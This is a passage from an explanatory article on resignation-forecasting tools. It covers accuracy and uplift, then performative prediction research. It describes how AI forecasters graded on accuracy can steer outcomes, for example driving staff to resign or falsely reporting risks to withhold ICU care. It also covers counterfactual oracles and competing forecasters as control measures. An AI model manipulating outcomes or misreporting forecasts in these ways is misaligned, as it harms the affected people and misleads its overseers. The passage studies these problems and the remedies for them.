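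IBM began using resignation forecasts to help set pay in 2012. *Case Study of IBM's Use of Cognitive People Analytics* (Sheopuri, 2018) describes a model that used 11 factors to predict who was likely to leave. The program compared the cost of a raise with the cost of losing the employee and recommended a raise where it looked worthwhile. According to *Innovative HR Analytics to Drive Business Results with Higher Impact* (Vanstraelen, 2016), human resources leaders had a dashboard of groups at risk of leaving, and managers received an email about their own staff. IBM offered the raises to people who had key skills and looked likely to leave.

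In April 2019, IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, said that the company could predict with 95% accuracy who would leave in the next six months. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *IBM predicts who's about to quit* (2019) describes one case, told by IBM's head of HR, Diane Gherson. The system flagged a software engineer whose three former classmates at IBM had been promoted faster than she had. Her manager hadn't known that she compared herself with them. IBM gave her more mentoring and harder assignments, and she was still there when Gherson told the story. She may have been about to leave before IBM stepped in, or just annoyed and planning to stay anyway.

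IBM has claimed large savings. Vanstraelen gives gross benefits of $397 million and net benefits of $271 million up to June 2015, which implies that the raises cost about $126 million. Sheopuri gives a net benefit of over $250 million by January 2018. Becker's Hospital Review reports in *IBM's 'predictive attrition program' can identify employees about to quit* that Rometty said in 2019 that the tool had saved $300 million. If all three figures measure the same thing, nearly all of the benefit came in the first three years, which would be odd for a program that was still running.

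To calculate any of these figures, IBM had to estimate how many departures it had prevented. Brian Kropp of the research firm Gartner told the Democrat-Gazette that replacing an employee costs about half that person's salary. For an employee earning $80,000, that is $40,000, so gross benefits of $397 million would mean that almost 10,000 people stayed only because of a raise. Counting them would require a comparison group of similar employees who got no raise, and none of these accounts describes one. Kropp, whose firm counted IBM as a client, said it was still somewhat unknown whether the suggested interventions would always work.

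Researchers at the University of Reading built a newer tool with the Royal Berkshire NHS Foundation Trust, which runs hospitals in southern England and employs about 7,500 people. The tool won a prize at the UK's National AI Awards in June 2026. According to the University of Reading's *Tool predicting NHS staff resignations scoops top AI prize* (2026), it estimates how likely an employee is to resign, gives managers an early warning, and shows HR teams the factors behind the estimate. People, not the software, make the final decisions, according to TechRadar's *A tool that can predict staff resignations at the NHS* (2026).

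The university's announcement doesn't report what managers did after a warning, how accurate the forecasts were or whether fewer people resigned, and it mentions no comparison group. The prize isn't evidence that the tool helps the trust keep staff, though it may well do so.

### What "95% accurate" can mean

Accuracy is the share of all employees for whom the forecast was right. Because most people stay, a forecast can be highly accurate without identifying a single leaver. *Machine Learning Applied to NHS Electronic Staff Records* (2025) reports that Ashford and St Peter's, another NHS trust, lost an average of 11% of its staff a year between 2018 and 2024. If they left at an even pace, a forecast every six months that nobody would leave would have been correct for about 94.5% of employees.

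Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, of whom 100 will leave in the next six months. Any forecast that is wrong about exactly 100 of the 2,000 is 95% accurate.

| Forecast | Employees flagged | Leavers among them | False alarms | Leavers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Flags a few people | 40 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Flags many people | 190 | 95 | 95 | 5 |

The first forecast is useless, while the last would be impressive even though half of its flags are false alarms. Rometty's claim, as the Democrat-Gazette reported it, could describe any of these forecasts.

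NHS SBS, a company that supplies business services to the health service, makes a similar claim about its work for Medway NHS Foundation Trust. It reports that its model predicted leavers with 95% accuracy "over a given period", but does not say how long that period was. Medway was losing 14% of its nurses a year. A prediction that every nurse would stay would be correct for 86% of nurses over a year, and for about 95% over four months.

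A forecast can also be useful despite low accuracy. In 2011, two analysts at Hewlett-Packard built a "Flight Risk" score for the company's 330,000 employees. INFORMS's *Predictive Analytics* (2013) reports that the 40% of employees with the highest scores included 75% of those who would quit. If 100 of 1,000 employees quit, flagging the 400 with the highest scores would catch 75 of them and raise 325 false alarms. The forecast would be 65% accurate, compared with 90% for flagging nobody. But about 19% of the flagged employees would quit, compared with 4% of the others, so the score would still help the company find employees at higher risk of quitting.

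Helen Poitevin, an analyst at Gartner, told SHRM, an association of HR professionals, in 2020 that she doubted vendors' claims of 90% accuracy or more, and that 70% or 80% was generally what to look for. That range is sensible if it refers to something like the share of leavers the model caught. If it refers to overall accuracy, a model that flagged nobody would usually score higher. A buyer needs to ask how many leavers the model caught and how many of its flags were right.

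Acting on the forecast also changes its accuracy. If raises persuade 60 of the 95 leavers flagged by the forecast with 190 flags to stay, that forecast ends up with 155 false alarms and 5 missed leavers. Its accuracy falls to 92%, while flagging nobody would now be 98% accurate. If managers instead treat flagged staff coldly and 40 of the original false alarms leave as well, accuracy rises to 97%. This is the same pattern as in the harmful self-fulfilling models described earlier, and a vendor paid for accuracy would earn more if managers treated flagged staff coldly than if they gave them raises.

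By 2019, IBM had been acting on its forecasts for about seven years. Unless it tested the model on people whose scores it had not acted on, the 95% accuracy figure partly reflected the effect of its own raises. The pandemic then changed why people stay in their jobs or leave them (Lewis, 2021, *Should I Stay or Should I Go*), so the figure is also a poor guide to later years.

The Ashford model had an AUC of 0.65. Its developers compare it to car insurers' models, which can identify what raises the risk of an accident but are not good at forecasting who will have one. They don't recommend using it to pick out individuals, and suggest instead that the trust recruit more people who live nearby, since staff who lived more than five miles away were more likely to leave.

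### How managers react to a flag

A manager can respond to a flag by offering a raise or a career talk or, as in the earlier examples, by giving up on the employee. Nearly all the documented cases are of helpful responses, and the companies themselves reported them. Besides the engineer's case, IBM described raises, public recognition and promotions for staff with hard-to-find skills. Hewlett-Packard gave its scores to only a few senior managers and credited them with helping to reduce turnover in a team of about 300 people that handled salespeople's pay. Turnover there fell to 15%, from 20% in some regions. INFORMS mentions no comparison group, and some of the fall may be regression to the mean. In a region with 100 people, the difference between 20 leavers and 15 could easily be due to chance.

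IBM didn't necessarily give flagged employees with less valuable skills or poor performance the same help as others, the Democrat-Gazette reports. Gherson said in SHRM's *How to Identify Your Company's Flight Risks* that people whose skills were in demand would get "a very high-touch" response. That may be a reasonable way to spend a limited budget, but it affects the data on who leaves. If only high performers get raises and the raises work, poor performance will predict leaving more strongly in a model retrained on the results, even though poor performers are no more likely to leave than before.

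The evidence for harmful reactions consists of warnings. Scott Mondore, who runs a data-analytics consultancy, told SHRM that managers might resent a flagged employee, try to fire them or cut back their professional development. He also considered it an unwanted reaction for managers to go out of their way to keep the person with money and perks. Ben Eubanks, an HR analyst, said that managers may not offer flagged staff a training course, although opportunities to grow are a major reason for staying. According to Poitevin, "a manager can never un-know that information". George LaRocque, another analyst, worried about badly handled conversations. In his example, an employee has to move in with a relative temporarily, the longer commute counts as a warning sign, and a manager who confronts the employee causes a departure that would not otherwise have happened.

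None of them described an actual case of this. Their warnings are plausible, and the earlier example in which managers' coldness doubled resignations shows how much damage such reactions could do. The shortage of documented cases is only weak evidence that harm is rare, because a company has little reason to publicize that a manager shunned a good employee, and the manager may not realize it happened.

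Managers' good and bad reactions can also offset each other in the total number of resignations. Suppose 100 flagged employees each have a 40% chance of leaving. Sixty have managers who help, which lowers the chance to 25%, and 40 have managers who withdraw, which raises it to 60%. The expected number of leavers is 15 + 24 = 39, almost the same as the 40 expected if nobody had seen a score. The company might conclude that the flags made no difference, and it would need a record of what each manager did to discover that they had.

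Showing managers the reasons for a score, as the Royal Berkshire tool does, may help them have a better conversation. But a factor that improves a forecast may not cause people to leave. Hewlett-Packard found that in the team that handled salespeople's pay, employees with more promotions were more likely to quit unless they had also had a larger raise. The promotions had likely made them more attractive to other employers while their pay lagged behind, but a manager who took "many promotions" as the cause might stop promoting people. Managers cannot control some other factors, such as an employee's age or distance from home.

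Several of the experts would avoid the problem by not naming individuals. Toby Roger of Culture Amp, which runs employee surveys, told SHRM that the company typically reports results for groups of 15 or more. One reason he gave is that people who expect managers to see their answers tend to skip the survey or give "pat responses". A manager who knows only that the team has a high risk of resignations can still improve schedules, training or their own behavior. Group reporting rules out individual raises like those IBM offered, but that may not matter much if most of the risk comes from a few badly run departments.

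### Looking ready to leave

An employee who wants a raise has a reason to look as if they might quit. SHRM lists time since the last promotion, absences, commute time and activity on LinkedIn, a professional networking site, among the usual inputs to flight-risk models. Employees can't easily change how long ago they were promoted, but they can update a LinkedIn profile in a few minutes.

Whether an employee benefits from seeming likely to resign depends on the manager. Suppose it brings a 50% chance of a $4,000 raise and a 20% chance of losing a promotion worth $10,000. The expected gain and the expected loss are both $2,000, so there is no point in trying. The odds could be better for an employee with scarce skills at a company like IBM, and worse for one with a resentful manager.

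Employees who pretend they might leave would make a retention program look more successful. Suppose a model flags 100 employees as likely to resign, and all of them get raises. Without the raises 50 would have left, but the raises keep 20 of those, so 70 stay. Then 50 contented colleagues learn how to get flagged and receive the same raise. All 50 stay, as they would have anyway. The share of flagged employees who stay rises from 70% to 80%, but the program costs 50% more and prevents no additional departures.

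Employees can do this only if they know about the score, and Hewlett-Packard's did not. The European Union's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if employers use it for decisions about promotion, dismissal or the terms of work, or to monitor and evaluate staff. That would probably include a score that determines who gets a raise. Employers will have to tell workers about such systems from December 2, 2027, a date set by the amendment described in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

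### Risk and uplift

To decide who should get an offer, an employer needs to know its uplift, which for resignations is

uplift = chance of leaving without the offer − chance of leaving with it.

A positive uplift means the offer helps keep the person, an uplift of zero means it is wasted, and a negative uplift means it drives the person away. *Qini-based Uplift Regression* (2019), which analyses an insurance company's customer retention campaign, explains that the aim is to find people who will respond only if contacted, and to avoid spending money on those who are very likely to switch anyway.

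A retention offer may have little effect on the employees at highest risk of resigning because they have already decided to leave. James Kendall, head of workforce intelligence at Medway, told NHS SBS that in most cases people make up their minds long before they resign. He was arguing for early warnings. But if a model learns to recognize the behavior of people who have already accepted another job, it will give its highest scores to people an offer can no longer influence.

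In the following invented example, the employer has four groups of 100 people and can offer each person a raise of $4,000.

| Group | Leave without the raise | Leave with the raise | Departures prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have another job lined up | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Unhappy with their pay | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Mostly content | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Settled, and not thinking about pay | 5 | 8 | −3 |

An employer that can fund 100 raises and chooses recipients by predicted risk will give them all to the first group. The raises will cost $400,000 and prevent no resignations. But 40 of the 100 employees will stay anyway, and if the employer counts each of them as a saved replacement cost of $40,000, it will report gross savings of $1.6 million.

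Giving raises to the second group alone prevents 20 departures at a cost of $20,000 each, half the cost of a replacement. The raise recurs every year, so if it has no further effect, a second year would use up the saving. Giving everyone a raise costs $1.6 million and prevents only 19 departures, because the raise leads a few settled employees to wonder what they could earn elsewhere.

Nobody can observe an individual's uplift, but the employer can estimate a group's average uplift by making the offer to a random half of the group. In the example, about 60 people in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting the second group's fall from 30% to 10%. The employer would also have to identify the groups in advance, and most personnel records don't show who is unhappy with their pay.

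### When outreach drives customers away

The best-known experiments on this question involve customers rather than employees. For *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations*, Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher (2016) worked with a South American mobile-phone company that hoped to keep customers by moving them to plans that would save them money. The experiment covered 64,147 customers who were spending well above their monthly allowance. The company phoned 54,089 of them, chosen at random, to recommend a plan with a higher monthly fee that would have been cheaper overall. Anyone who accepted within a month got an extra $15 of credit in each of the next three months. The other 10,058 got no call.

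Over the next three months, 10.0% of the customers in the phoned group left the company, compared with 6.4% of the others. That difference means the calls caused more than 1,900 people to leave.

Ascarza and colleagues suggest two reasons. The call may have overcome customers' inertia by making them realize that switching was easy. In support of this, customers who turned down the offer were more likely to change plans later than customers who got no call (8.2% against 6.5%), and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how likely each customer was to accept. The call may also have drawn customers' attention to how much they had been overspending. The researchers couldn't see whether those who left had gone to a competitor.

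| Customers | Left, no-call group | Left, phoned group | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6.4% | 10.0% | 3.6 |
| Use was falling | 6.3% | 10.9% | 4.6 |
| Use was rising | 6.6% | 9.0% | 2.4 |
| Use varied a lot | 6.7% | 11.5% | 4.8 |
| Use was steadier | 6.1% | 8.8% | 2.7 |

Ascarza and colleagues conclude that the calls did the most harm among customers already at high risk of leaving. Data from the no-call group give this only limited support. In that group, customers whose use was falling were slightly less likely to leave than those whose use was rising, and customers with varied and steady use differed only a little in how likely they were to leave. Falling use does predict leaving in the full data, but the company had phoned 84% of those customers. The table shows more clearly that customers with almost the same risk can react very differently to the same call.

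The experiment also shows how a company could have missed the damage. Only 828 customers accepted the offer, while 53,261 refused it, and 10.1% of those who refused left. An analyst who compared only the customers who accepted with the no-call group would have called the campaign a success, because 5.9% of the first group left and 6.4% of the second. That comparison ignores everyone who refused, and people who accept a new plan are probably less inclined to leave in the first place. An employer makes the same mistake if it judges a retention scheme by the employees who accepted a mentor.

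This campaign did not select customers by a risk score, so it shows that outreach can backfire but not whether risk is a good basis for choosing whom to contact. Ascarza (2018), in *Retention Futility*, tests this in two more field experiments. The American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award* (2023) summarizes them. In one, a membership organization in North America added a gift to some of its renewal letters, and in the other, a mobile-phone company in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up.

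In Ascarza's method, a company makes a retention offer to a random part of a pilot group. Analysts compare outcomes with and without the offer, using a version of the random forest, to estimate how much each kind of customer responds. The company then makes the offer to the remaining customers with the largest estimated response. Choosing customers this way instead of by their risk of leaving lowered the share who left by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. In some cases, making the offer to the customers most likely to leave increased departures.

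These figures come from calculations on the experimental data, not from running two campaigns against each other. This is a reasonable way to compare rules for choosing people because the offers were random, so an analyst can take the customers a rule would have chosen and compare those who got the offer with those who didn't.

The same reasoning applies to staff, but the numbers probably don't. Changing phone company takes little effort, and many customers hardly think about the one they have, so a call can prompt them to consider leaving. Changing jobs is a much bigger decision, and employees think about their jobs every day, so a conversation about their career is less likely to be what first makes them consider it. If this is right, outreach should backfire less often at work.

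But other differences make retention efforts riskier or harder for employers. An employer who makes an unwelcome approach also decides whether the employee gets a promotion, whereas a phone company has no such power over its customers. Colleagues may hear about a raise and ask for one too, or resent not getting one, whereas a phone customer seldom knows what other customers pay. A pay review could also have the same effect as the phone company's reminder of overspending, if it shows an employee how far their salary has fallen behind the market. And employers have far fewer people to experiment on, so they will find it harder to tell which employees respond.

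### Evidence from employees

Rombaut and Guerry (2020), in *The effectiveness of employee retention through an uplift modeling approach*, applied uplift modeling to HR data and found that pay and recognition had a positive average effect on retention, while training and flexible working did not. Their method also estimates the effect for each individual, so an employer could tailor offers to each person.

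Rombaut and Guerry's abstract mentions no random assignment, so raises could look less effective than they are if managers give them mainly to people who have threatened to leave (confounding by indication). Raises will look more effective than they are if they go mainly to favorites who were going to stay anyway. Training may seem ineffective because employees who want to change careers are keen to take courses. The results are therefore more useful for deciding which offers to test than for deciding who should get them.

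*Middle Managers, Personnel Turnover and Performance* (Friebel, Heinz and Zubanov, 2020) reports a randomized trial of a simpler intervention than forecasting. The chief executive of a retail chain asked the managers of some stores to "do what they can" to reduce the number of employees who quit. According to the University of Konstanz, the company was in eastern Europe and had 5,500 staff, about 80% of whom quit each year. In the stores whose managers got the request, the quit rate fell by a fifth to a quarter. The effect lasted nine months, faded, and came back after a reminder.

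The managers had no risk scores, so the trial shows that attention from managers can reduce resignations without a forecast. So many people were leaving that a manager could assume nearly everybody was at risk. Managers might have more use for a score in a hospital that loses 11% of its staff a year. Still, a company that introduces a forecast usually also tells its managers to care about retention, and any fall in resignations might come from that message alone. The effect in the trial also faded, so a company that measured only the first few months of a new program would overestimate its lasting effect.

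Friebel and colleagues also found that as retention improved, the managers spent more time on personnel matters and less on customer service, and the stores' sales did not change. A retention forecast might reduce the extra personnel work by helping managers decide where to focus. To test this, an employer could ask all managers to reduce resignations but give forecast scores to only a random half of the managers.

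Royal Berkshire is about large enough for a useful trial. If 11% of its staff leave each year, as at Ashford, and the trust showed managers the scores for half of its 7,500 employees, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 9% over a year. That 18% reduction is slightly smaller than the effect in the stores. Randomizing whole wards would be better, for the same reason as with sports teams, but it would require somewhat more people or a longer trial. If all managers got the request to reduce resignations, the scores would have to achieve the 18% reduction on top of any effect of the request, so one year at one trust might not be enough.

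## What happens when a forecaster is rewarded for accuracy

Vendors advertise the accuracy of their resignation forecasts, and employers may choose a vendor on that basis. Rewarding accuracy works well when the forecast doesn't affect the event, but if it does, a forecaster can also earn the reward by making people easier to predict.

A proper scoring rule grades forecasts so that honest probabilities get the best expected score, provided the forecast does not affect the event. Squared error is one example. Suppose a forecaster believes that an employee has a 30% chance of resigning and announces a probability of p. The penalty is (1 − p)² if the employee resigns and p² if the employee stays, so the expected penalty is 0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p². It is lowest, at 0.21, for the honest forecast of 0.3, and rises to 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5 and 0.30 for a forecast of 0.

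A 1956 paper by John McCarthy, quoted in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025), lists among its assumptions that the forecaster does not affect the event being predicted. Most later work on scoring rules makes the same assumption without stating it.

### Two forecasts with the same score

Suppose managers withdraw from employees who seem likely to leave, so that announcing a resignation risk of p makes the true risk

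q = 0.1 + 0.8p.

The reaction is the same as in the earlier example of cold managers, but stronger. A self-consistent forecast equals the true risk once people have heard it. The only one here is 0.5, because 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. Under squared error, this is also the performatively stable forecast. As before, the expected squared error is the event's unpredictability, q(1 − q), plus a penalty for the gap between the true risk q and the forecast p, (q − p)².

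| Announced risk | Resignation rate that follows | Unpredictability | Penalty for being wrong | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 26% | 0.192 | 0.004 | 0.196 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 74% | 0.192 | 0.004 | 0.196 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The only honest forecast has the worst score. A forecaster graded on accuracy would announce 0 or 1 and has no reason to prefer either, although in a company of 1,000 people, 100 would leave if it announced 0 and 900 if it announced 1. If instead q = 0.12 + 0.8p, announcing 0 has an error of 0.12 and announcing 1 has an error of 0.08, so the forecaster does best by announcing that everybody will leave, and 92% do. This can happen without any ill will towards the staff, because the mass resignation is slightly easier to predict.

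Honest forecasting doesn't protect the staff either. Half of them leave if the self-consistent forecast is announced. Announcing 0 instead is wrong by ten percentage points, because 10% still leave, but it keeps 40% of the workforce who would otherwise have left.

The same limitation applies to Perdomo's result, mentioned earlier, that anyone can efficiently find calibrated forecasts of social events. The method keeps a running total of its past errors, giving more weight to cases and forecasts like the current one. It then picks a forecast that makes this total zero. If none does, it picks one for which any new error will push the total back towards zero. After many rounds, the analyst forecasts each new case with a rule picked at random from those accumulated. Halving the remaining calibration error takes about four times as many cases. The result allows for forecasts that change outcomes,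 but not for people who change the model's inputs.

Such forecasts can match the outcomes so well that the forecaster seems to have no influence. Perdomo gives an example in which this match is of little use. Announcing a risk of 0.5 or less makes the true risk 0.01 higher than announced, and announcing more than 0.5 makes it 0.01 lower, so no single forecast is right. Choosing at random between 0.5 and a number just above it is almost perfectly calibrated, but has an expected squared error of 0.25, as bad as predicting a coin toss. Announcing 0 or 1 would have an expected squared error of only 0.01.

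Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster must also steer outcomes, which is right if the aim is a low error. But the resignation example shows that steering towards a low error can lead everyone in an office to resign. An employer would therefore have to score the forecaster on the outcome it wants as well as on accuracy, which Perdomo notes is possible.

### How far the best-scoring forecast is from the truth

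In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study an expert who knows how the world will respond to each forecast but is scored by someone who doesn't. They prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule (one under which the honest forecast is normally the single best), there are cases where only one forecast is self-consistent, meaning it remains correct after the world responds to it, but another forecast scores better. This can happen even if the true probability always moves by less than the forecast does.

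They also show that such cases are typical. If the response is smooth and drawn at random from a broad class, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, unless it is a forecast of certainty. Under squared error, moving a small distance d away from a self-consistent forecast adds a penalty proportional to d², but it changes the unpredictability of the event in proportion to d. When d is small, d² is much smaller, so a small move in the right direction improves the expected score. The exceptions are when the event's probability doesn't respond to the forecast at that point or is exactly 0.5. The probability is exactly 0.5 in the resignation example, but the self-consistent forecast there is the worst one available.

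The gap between the best-scoring forecast and the truth is small if the forecaster has little influence. Let L be the most that the true probability can move for each point of change in the forecast. For a yes-or-no event and squared error, Oesterheld and colleagues' result means that

|p − q| ≤ L × |p − 0.5|.

In the first football example, L was 0.5 and the most accurate forecast was 0.325. The limit on that forecast's error is 0.5 × 0.175, or 0.0875, which equals the gap between the forecast and the true risk of 0.2375. If L is 0.1, the forecast can be wrong by at most five percentage points.

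The size of the gap also depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic rule grades a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Developers use the same measure to train large language models to predict text. With this rule and an L of 0.1, the gap is at most about 2.2 points instead of five.

For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that make the gap between the forecast and the resulting probability arbitrarily small. In the resignation example, a rule that limits the gap to one point would lead the forecaster to announce 55%, and 54% would leave. But that rule penalizes a small misstatement about 600,000 times as heavily when the true risk is near two thirds as when it is near one half. An employer could hardly pay a consultant on those terms, and an AI system trained this way might learn to forecast well near two thirds and badly near one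 half. The paper proves that every rule with such a guarantee has a similar defect.

With three or more outcomes, such as staying, resigning and moving to another department, no proper scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small. The remaining gap grows with the forecaster's influence.

### Fitting outcomes and choosing them

A forecaster can exploit its influence on behavior only if it compares the effects of different forecasts, and ordinary model fitting doesn't do that. Suppose a published forecast puts resignation risk at 20% and 26% of employees leave. An analyst who retrains the model on those records treats the 26% as independent of the forecast and raises the forecast towards 26%. Repeated retraining moves the forecast to 50%, even though the error gets worse along the way.

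Suppose the analyst instead tries several forecasts, observes what follows each and keeps the one with the lowest error. Announcing 0.2 gives an error of 0.196 and announcing 0.1 gives an error of 0.154, so the analyst lowers the forecast and eventually reaches 0. An analyst who started above 0.5 would eventually reach 1. This method uses the same measure of error as the earlier one and can start from the same forecast, but it selects which outcomes occur instead of fitting the forecast to them.

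A system learns to choose forecasts for their effects only if its training rewards each forecast according to the outcomes it produced. Oesterheld and colleagues name several methods that do this. One is reinforcement learning with policy gradients, which makes an output more likely if it earned a high reward. Another is to learn to estimate the score each possible forecast would earn, then announce the forecast with the highest estimate. A developer could also create the incentive accidentally by testing many versions of a learning algorithm in live use and keeping the one with the best total score.

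Hudson (2025) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that competition between firms can have the same effect. Suppose ten vendors each serve a different employer, and each always gives its own fixed forecast, with forecasts ranging from 0.05 to 0.95. If the vendor with the largest error goes out of business each year, those with forecasts near the middle disappear first and those with the most extreme forecasts survive, even if none of them knows that its forecasts affect anyone.

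Hudson also considers models that search for the forecast with the best expected score, either because developers built them to or because they learned to. A model trained only on historical data might do this once it can influence events, but whether it will is harder to predict from the training method. Oesterheld and colleagues expect that such a model may never learn to take its own effects into account, but they also warn that in new situations a model can pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded. Both papers use proofs and small simulations to show which kinds of training create the incentive, but they don't measure how often commercial models act on it.

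### Grading only hidden forecasts

One remedy is to grade only forecasts that nobody has seen. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose this in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) for an oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions. Usually people read the oracle's answer, and the oracle gets no reward. Occasionally, at random, an automated process hides the answer from everyone until the outcome is known, then grades it with a proper scoring rule. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this a counterfactual oracle because it scores best by forecasting what would happen if nobody read its answer. A workplace holdout group is similar, except that managers still see other employees' scores.

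In the resignation example, suppose 10% of employees leave when managers see no forecast. The counterfactual oracle's forecast would then be 10%. Once managers see this forecast, the true risk rises to 18%, so the forecast is correct only for the case where they don't see it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke use a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. A company that would earn b with no published forecast earns 0.7b + 0.6p if the network publishes a forecast of p. The network learns to forecast b correctly, so its error on unpublished forecasts falls to zero. But a company that would have earned 6 earns 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The only forecast for that company that would be correct once published is 10.5, and nothing in its training leads the network to that forecast.

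An employer who wants a warning may need exactly this kind of forecast, which estimates the risk if nobody reads it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that people who ask an oracle about future dangers want predictions that they can prevent from coming true. A manager who wants fewer people to leave can use a forecast that 10% would leave if nobody read it, although it doesn't predict how many will leave in the end.

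The method has several drawbacks. If the system hides 1% of its forecasts, it learns from only one forecast in 100. Some of the hidden forecasts will be warnings that could have helped somebody. The question must also have an answer when the forecast stays hidden. For example, Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors also test the treatment when the forecast is hidden.

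A second forecaster can also undo the benefit of hiding a forecast. If the first forecaster's answer is hidden and staff respond by asking another forecaster the same question, the first will score better by anticipating the effect of the second one's answer. The same problem arises when several firms forecast the same event and hide their answers at different times, because each firm's system learns from events that the others' forecasts have influenced. The firms could solve this by hiding their forecasts at the same time, but competitors might not agree to that.

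The post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* compares the idea to ordinary machine learning, and Paul Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* argues that a similar analysis applies to the supervised systems people are likely to build. Developers often keep collecting training data while a system is in use, so they would only have to pick some live cases at random and make sure nobody saw the forecasts for them. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* suggests hiding forecasts only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning. This avoids withholding real warnings, but the forecasts are then only as good as the system's model of that world.

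Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design restricts the oracle to a short list of answers that its designers consider harmless. This would not help in the resignation example, because even a list containing only 0 and 1 would include the forecast that drives away 90% of the staff. They advise against asking this kind of oracle any question whose answer could make an unlikely outcome likely.

### Forecasts for each possible action

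An employer can ask how likely an employee is to resign with a raise and without one, instead of asking whether she will resign. Boeken and colleagues show that each of these two questions has a fixed correct answer if the forecast affects her resignation only through the employer's decision about the raise, and nothing else influences both that decision and her resignation. If the employee hears the forecast and reacts to it, the correct answers may no longer be fixed.

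The forecaster can still influence which action the employer takes. Hudson gives the example of an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the true risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. If the unit asks for a single forecast, the most accurate one is 70%, which is just too low to trigger the extra care.

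Asking for a forecast under each action doesn't solve this. If the forecaster is honest, the unit provides the extra care, 20% of these patients die, and the expected squared error is 0.16. If the forecaster says that the risk is 90% without the care and 95% with it, the unit withholds the care and 90% die. The expected squared error falls to 0.09 because the unit can grade only the forecast for the action it took, which was correct, and nobody finds out that the 95% was false. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best.

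Researchers have proposed at least three ways around the problem:

- **Random actions.** The unit could take each action with some known probability and give rare actions more weight in the grade. If it withheld care from one patient in 100 at random, each of those cases would count 100 times. A false forecast would then be costly, but the unit would have to knowingly give some patients worse treatment. The rarer the bad action is, the more data the method needs.
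- **Payment by results.** The unit could pay the forecaster according to how many patients survive. The forecaster then has a reason to recommend the best action, but not to give accurate probabilities, since forecasts of 80% and 30% would lead to the same care as 90% and 20%. Boeken and colleagues add a bonus for accuracy that is too small to outweigh the difference between the actions. Somebody still has to put a value on every outcome, which is harder when an employer is weighing salaries against resignations than when a hospital is counting deaths.
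- **Competition.** Hudson grades two or more forecasters on how much more accurate each is than its rivals. Making the event more predictable helps them all equally, so nobody gains from it. If one forecaster claims that 95% will die with the extra care, a rival can say 20%, and the unit, which goes by the most favorable forecast for each action, will provide the care and see that the rival was right.

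Hudson's proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. It also assumes that the decision-maker commits to a rule for handling disagreements, but a doctor with two conflicting forecasts may not want to trust the more hopeful one. In small simulations, models trained to compete did not learn to manipulate the decision. When a model had already learned to manipulate, competition removed the behavior faster than directly removing the incentive did.

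### Choosing a self-consistent forecast

Boeken and colleagues also propose a way to stop rewarding predictability without asking about each action. The reward for steering comes from the unpredictability term, q(1 − q), so they grade only the penalty for being wrong, (q − p)². The grader doesn't know q, but can estimate the penalty from a group of n people who received the same forecast. If a share r of them resign, the estimate is

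(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

The subtraction corrects for random differences between r and q. In the resignation example, a forecast of 0.5 has an average penalty of zero, while forecasts of 0 and 1 each have an average penalty of 0.01. The honest forecast now gets the best grade, but half of the staff still leave. The correction is right only if people decide independently, so it would be wrong for a team where one resignation causes others.

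Sometimes there are several self-consistent forecasts, and then someone can choose the one with the best consequences. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, the same situation that Merton described. If the forecast is p, the probability of a run is

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The self-consistent forecasts for the probability of a run are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Depositors would presumably prefer 0.1. Retraining leads to 0.1 from any starting forecast below 0.6 and to 0.9 from any above it, so the outcome depends on where the analysts happened to start. Of the three self-consistent forecasts, squared error scores 0.1 and 0.9 equally. If the forecaster is free to announce any probability, the best-scoring forecast is that a run is certain, and the chance of a run is then 95%.

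The newspaper could avoid this by choosing 0.1 itself. But it would need to know how depositors respond to the whole range of forecasts, and it could hardly test a forecast of 0.9 on a real bank. Somebody also has to decide whose interests count, which is easy for a bank run but harder when a forecast helps an employer at its employees' expense. Readers might trust the newspaper less if they knew it had picked the number for its effect, even though the number was true. Their response would then change, and 0.1 might no longer be self-consistent.

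In the resignation example, 0.5 is the only self-consistent forecast, so there is no other to choose. The employer would do better to change how managers react. If training managers not to withdraw from people with high scores reduced the response to q = 0.1 + 0.2p, the self-consistent forecast would fall to 0.125. A forecaster graded on squared error would instead announce 0, and 10% would leave, the same share as if managers had heard no forecast.

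## AI systems trained on how people respond

A forecaster graded on accuracy can score better by making people more predictable. Other AI systems are trained on people's reactions, so their training can reward influencing people more directly. A recommender system, which chooses the articles or videos an app shows, is typically trained to increase clicks or viewing time. A chatbot may be trained to get thumbs-up ratings or to keep users writing. Such systems can score better by serving people well or by changing them so that they click more often or give higher ratings.

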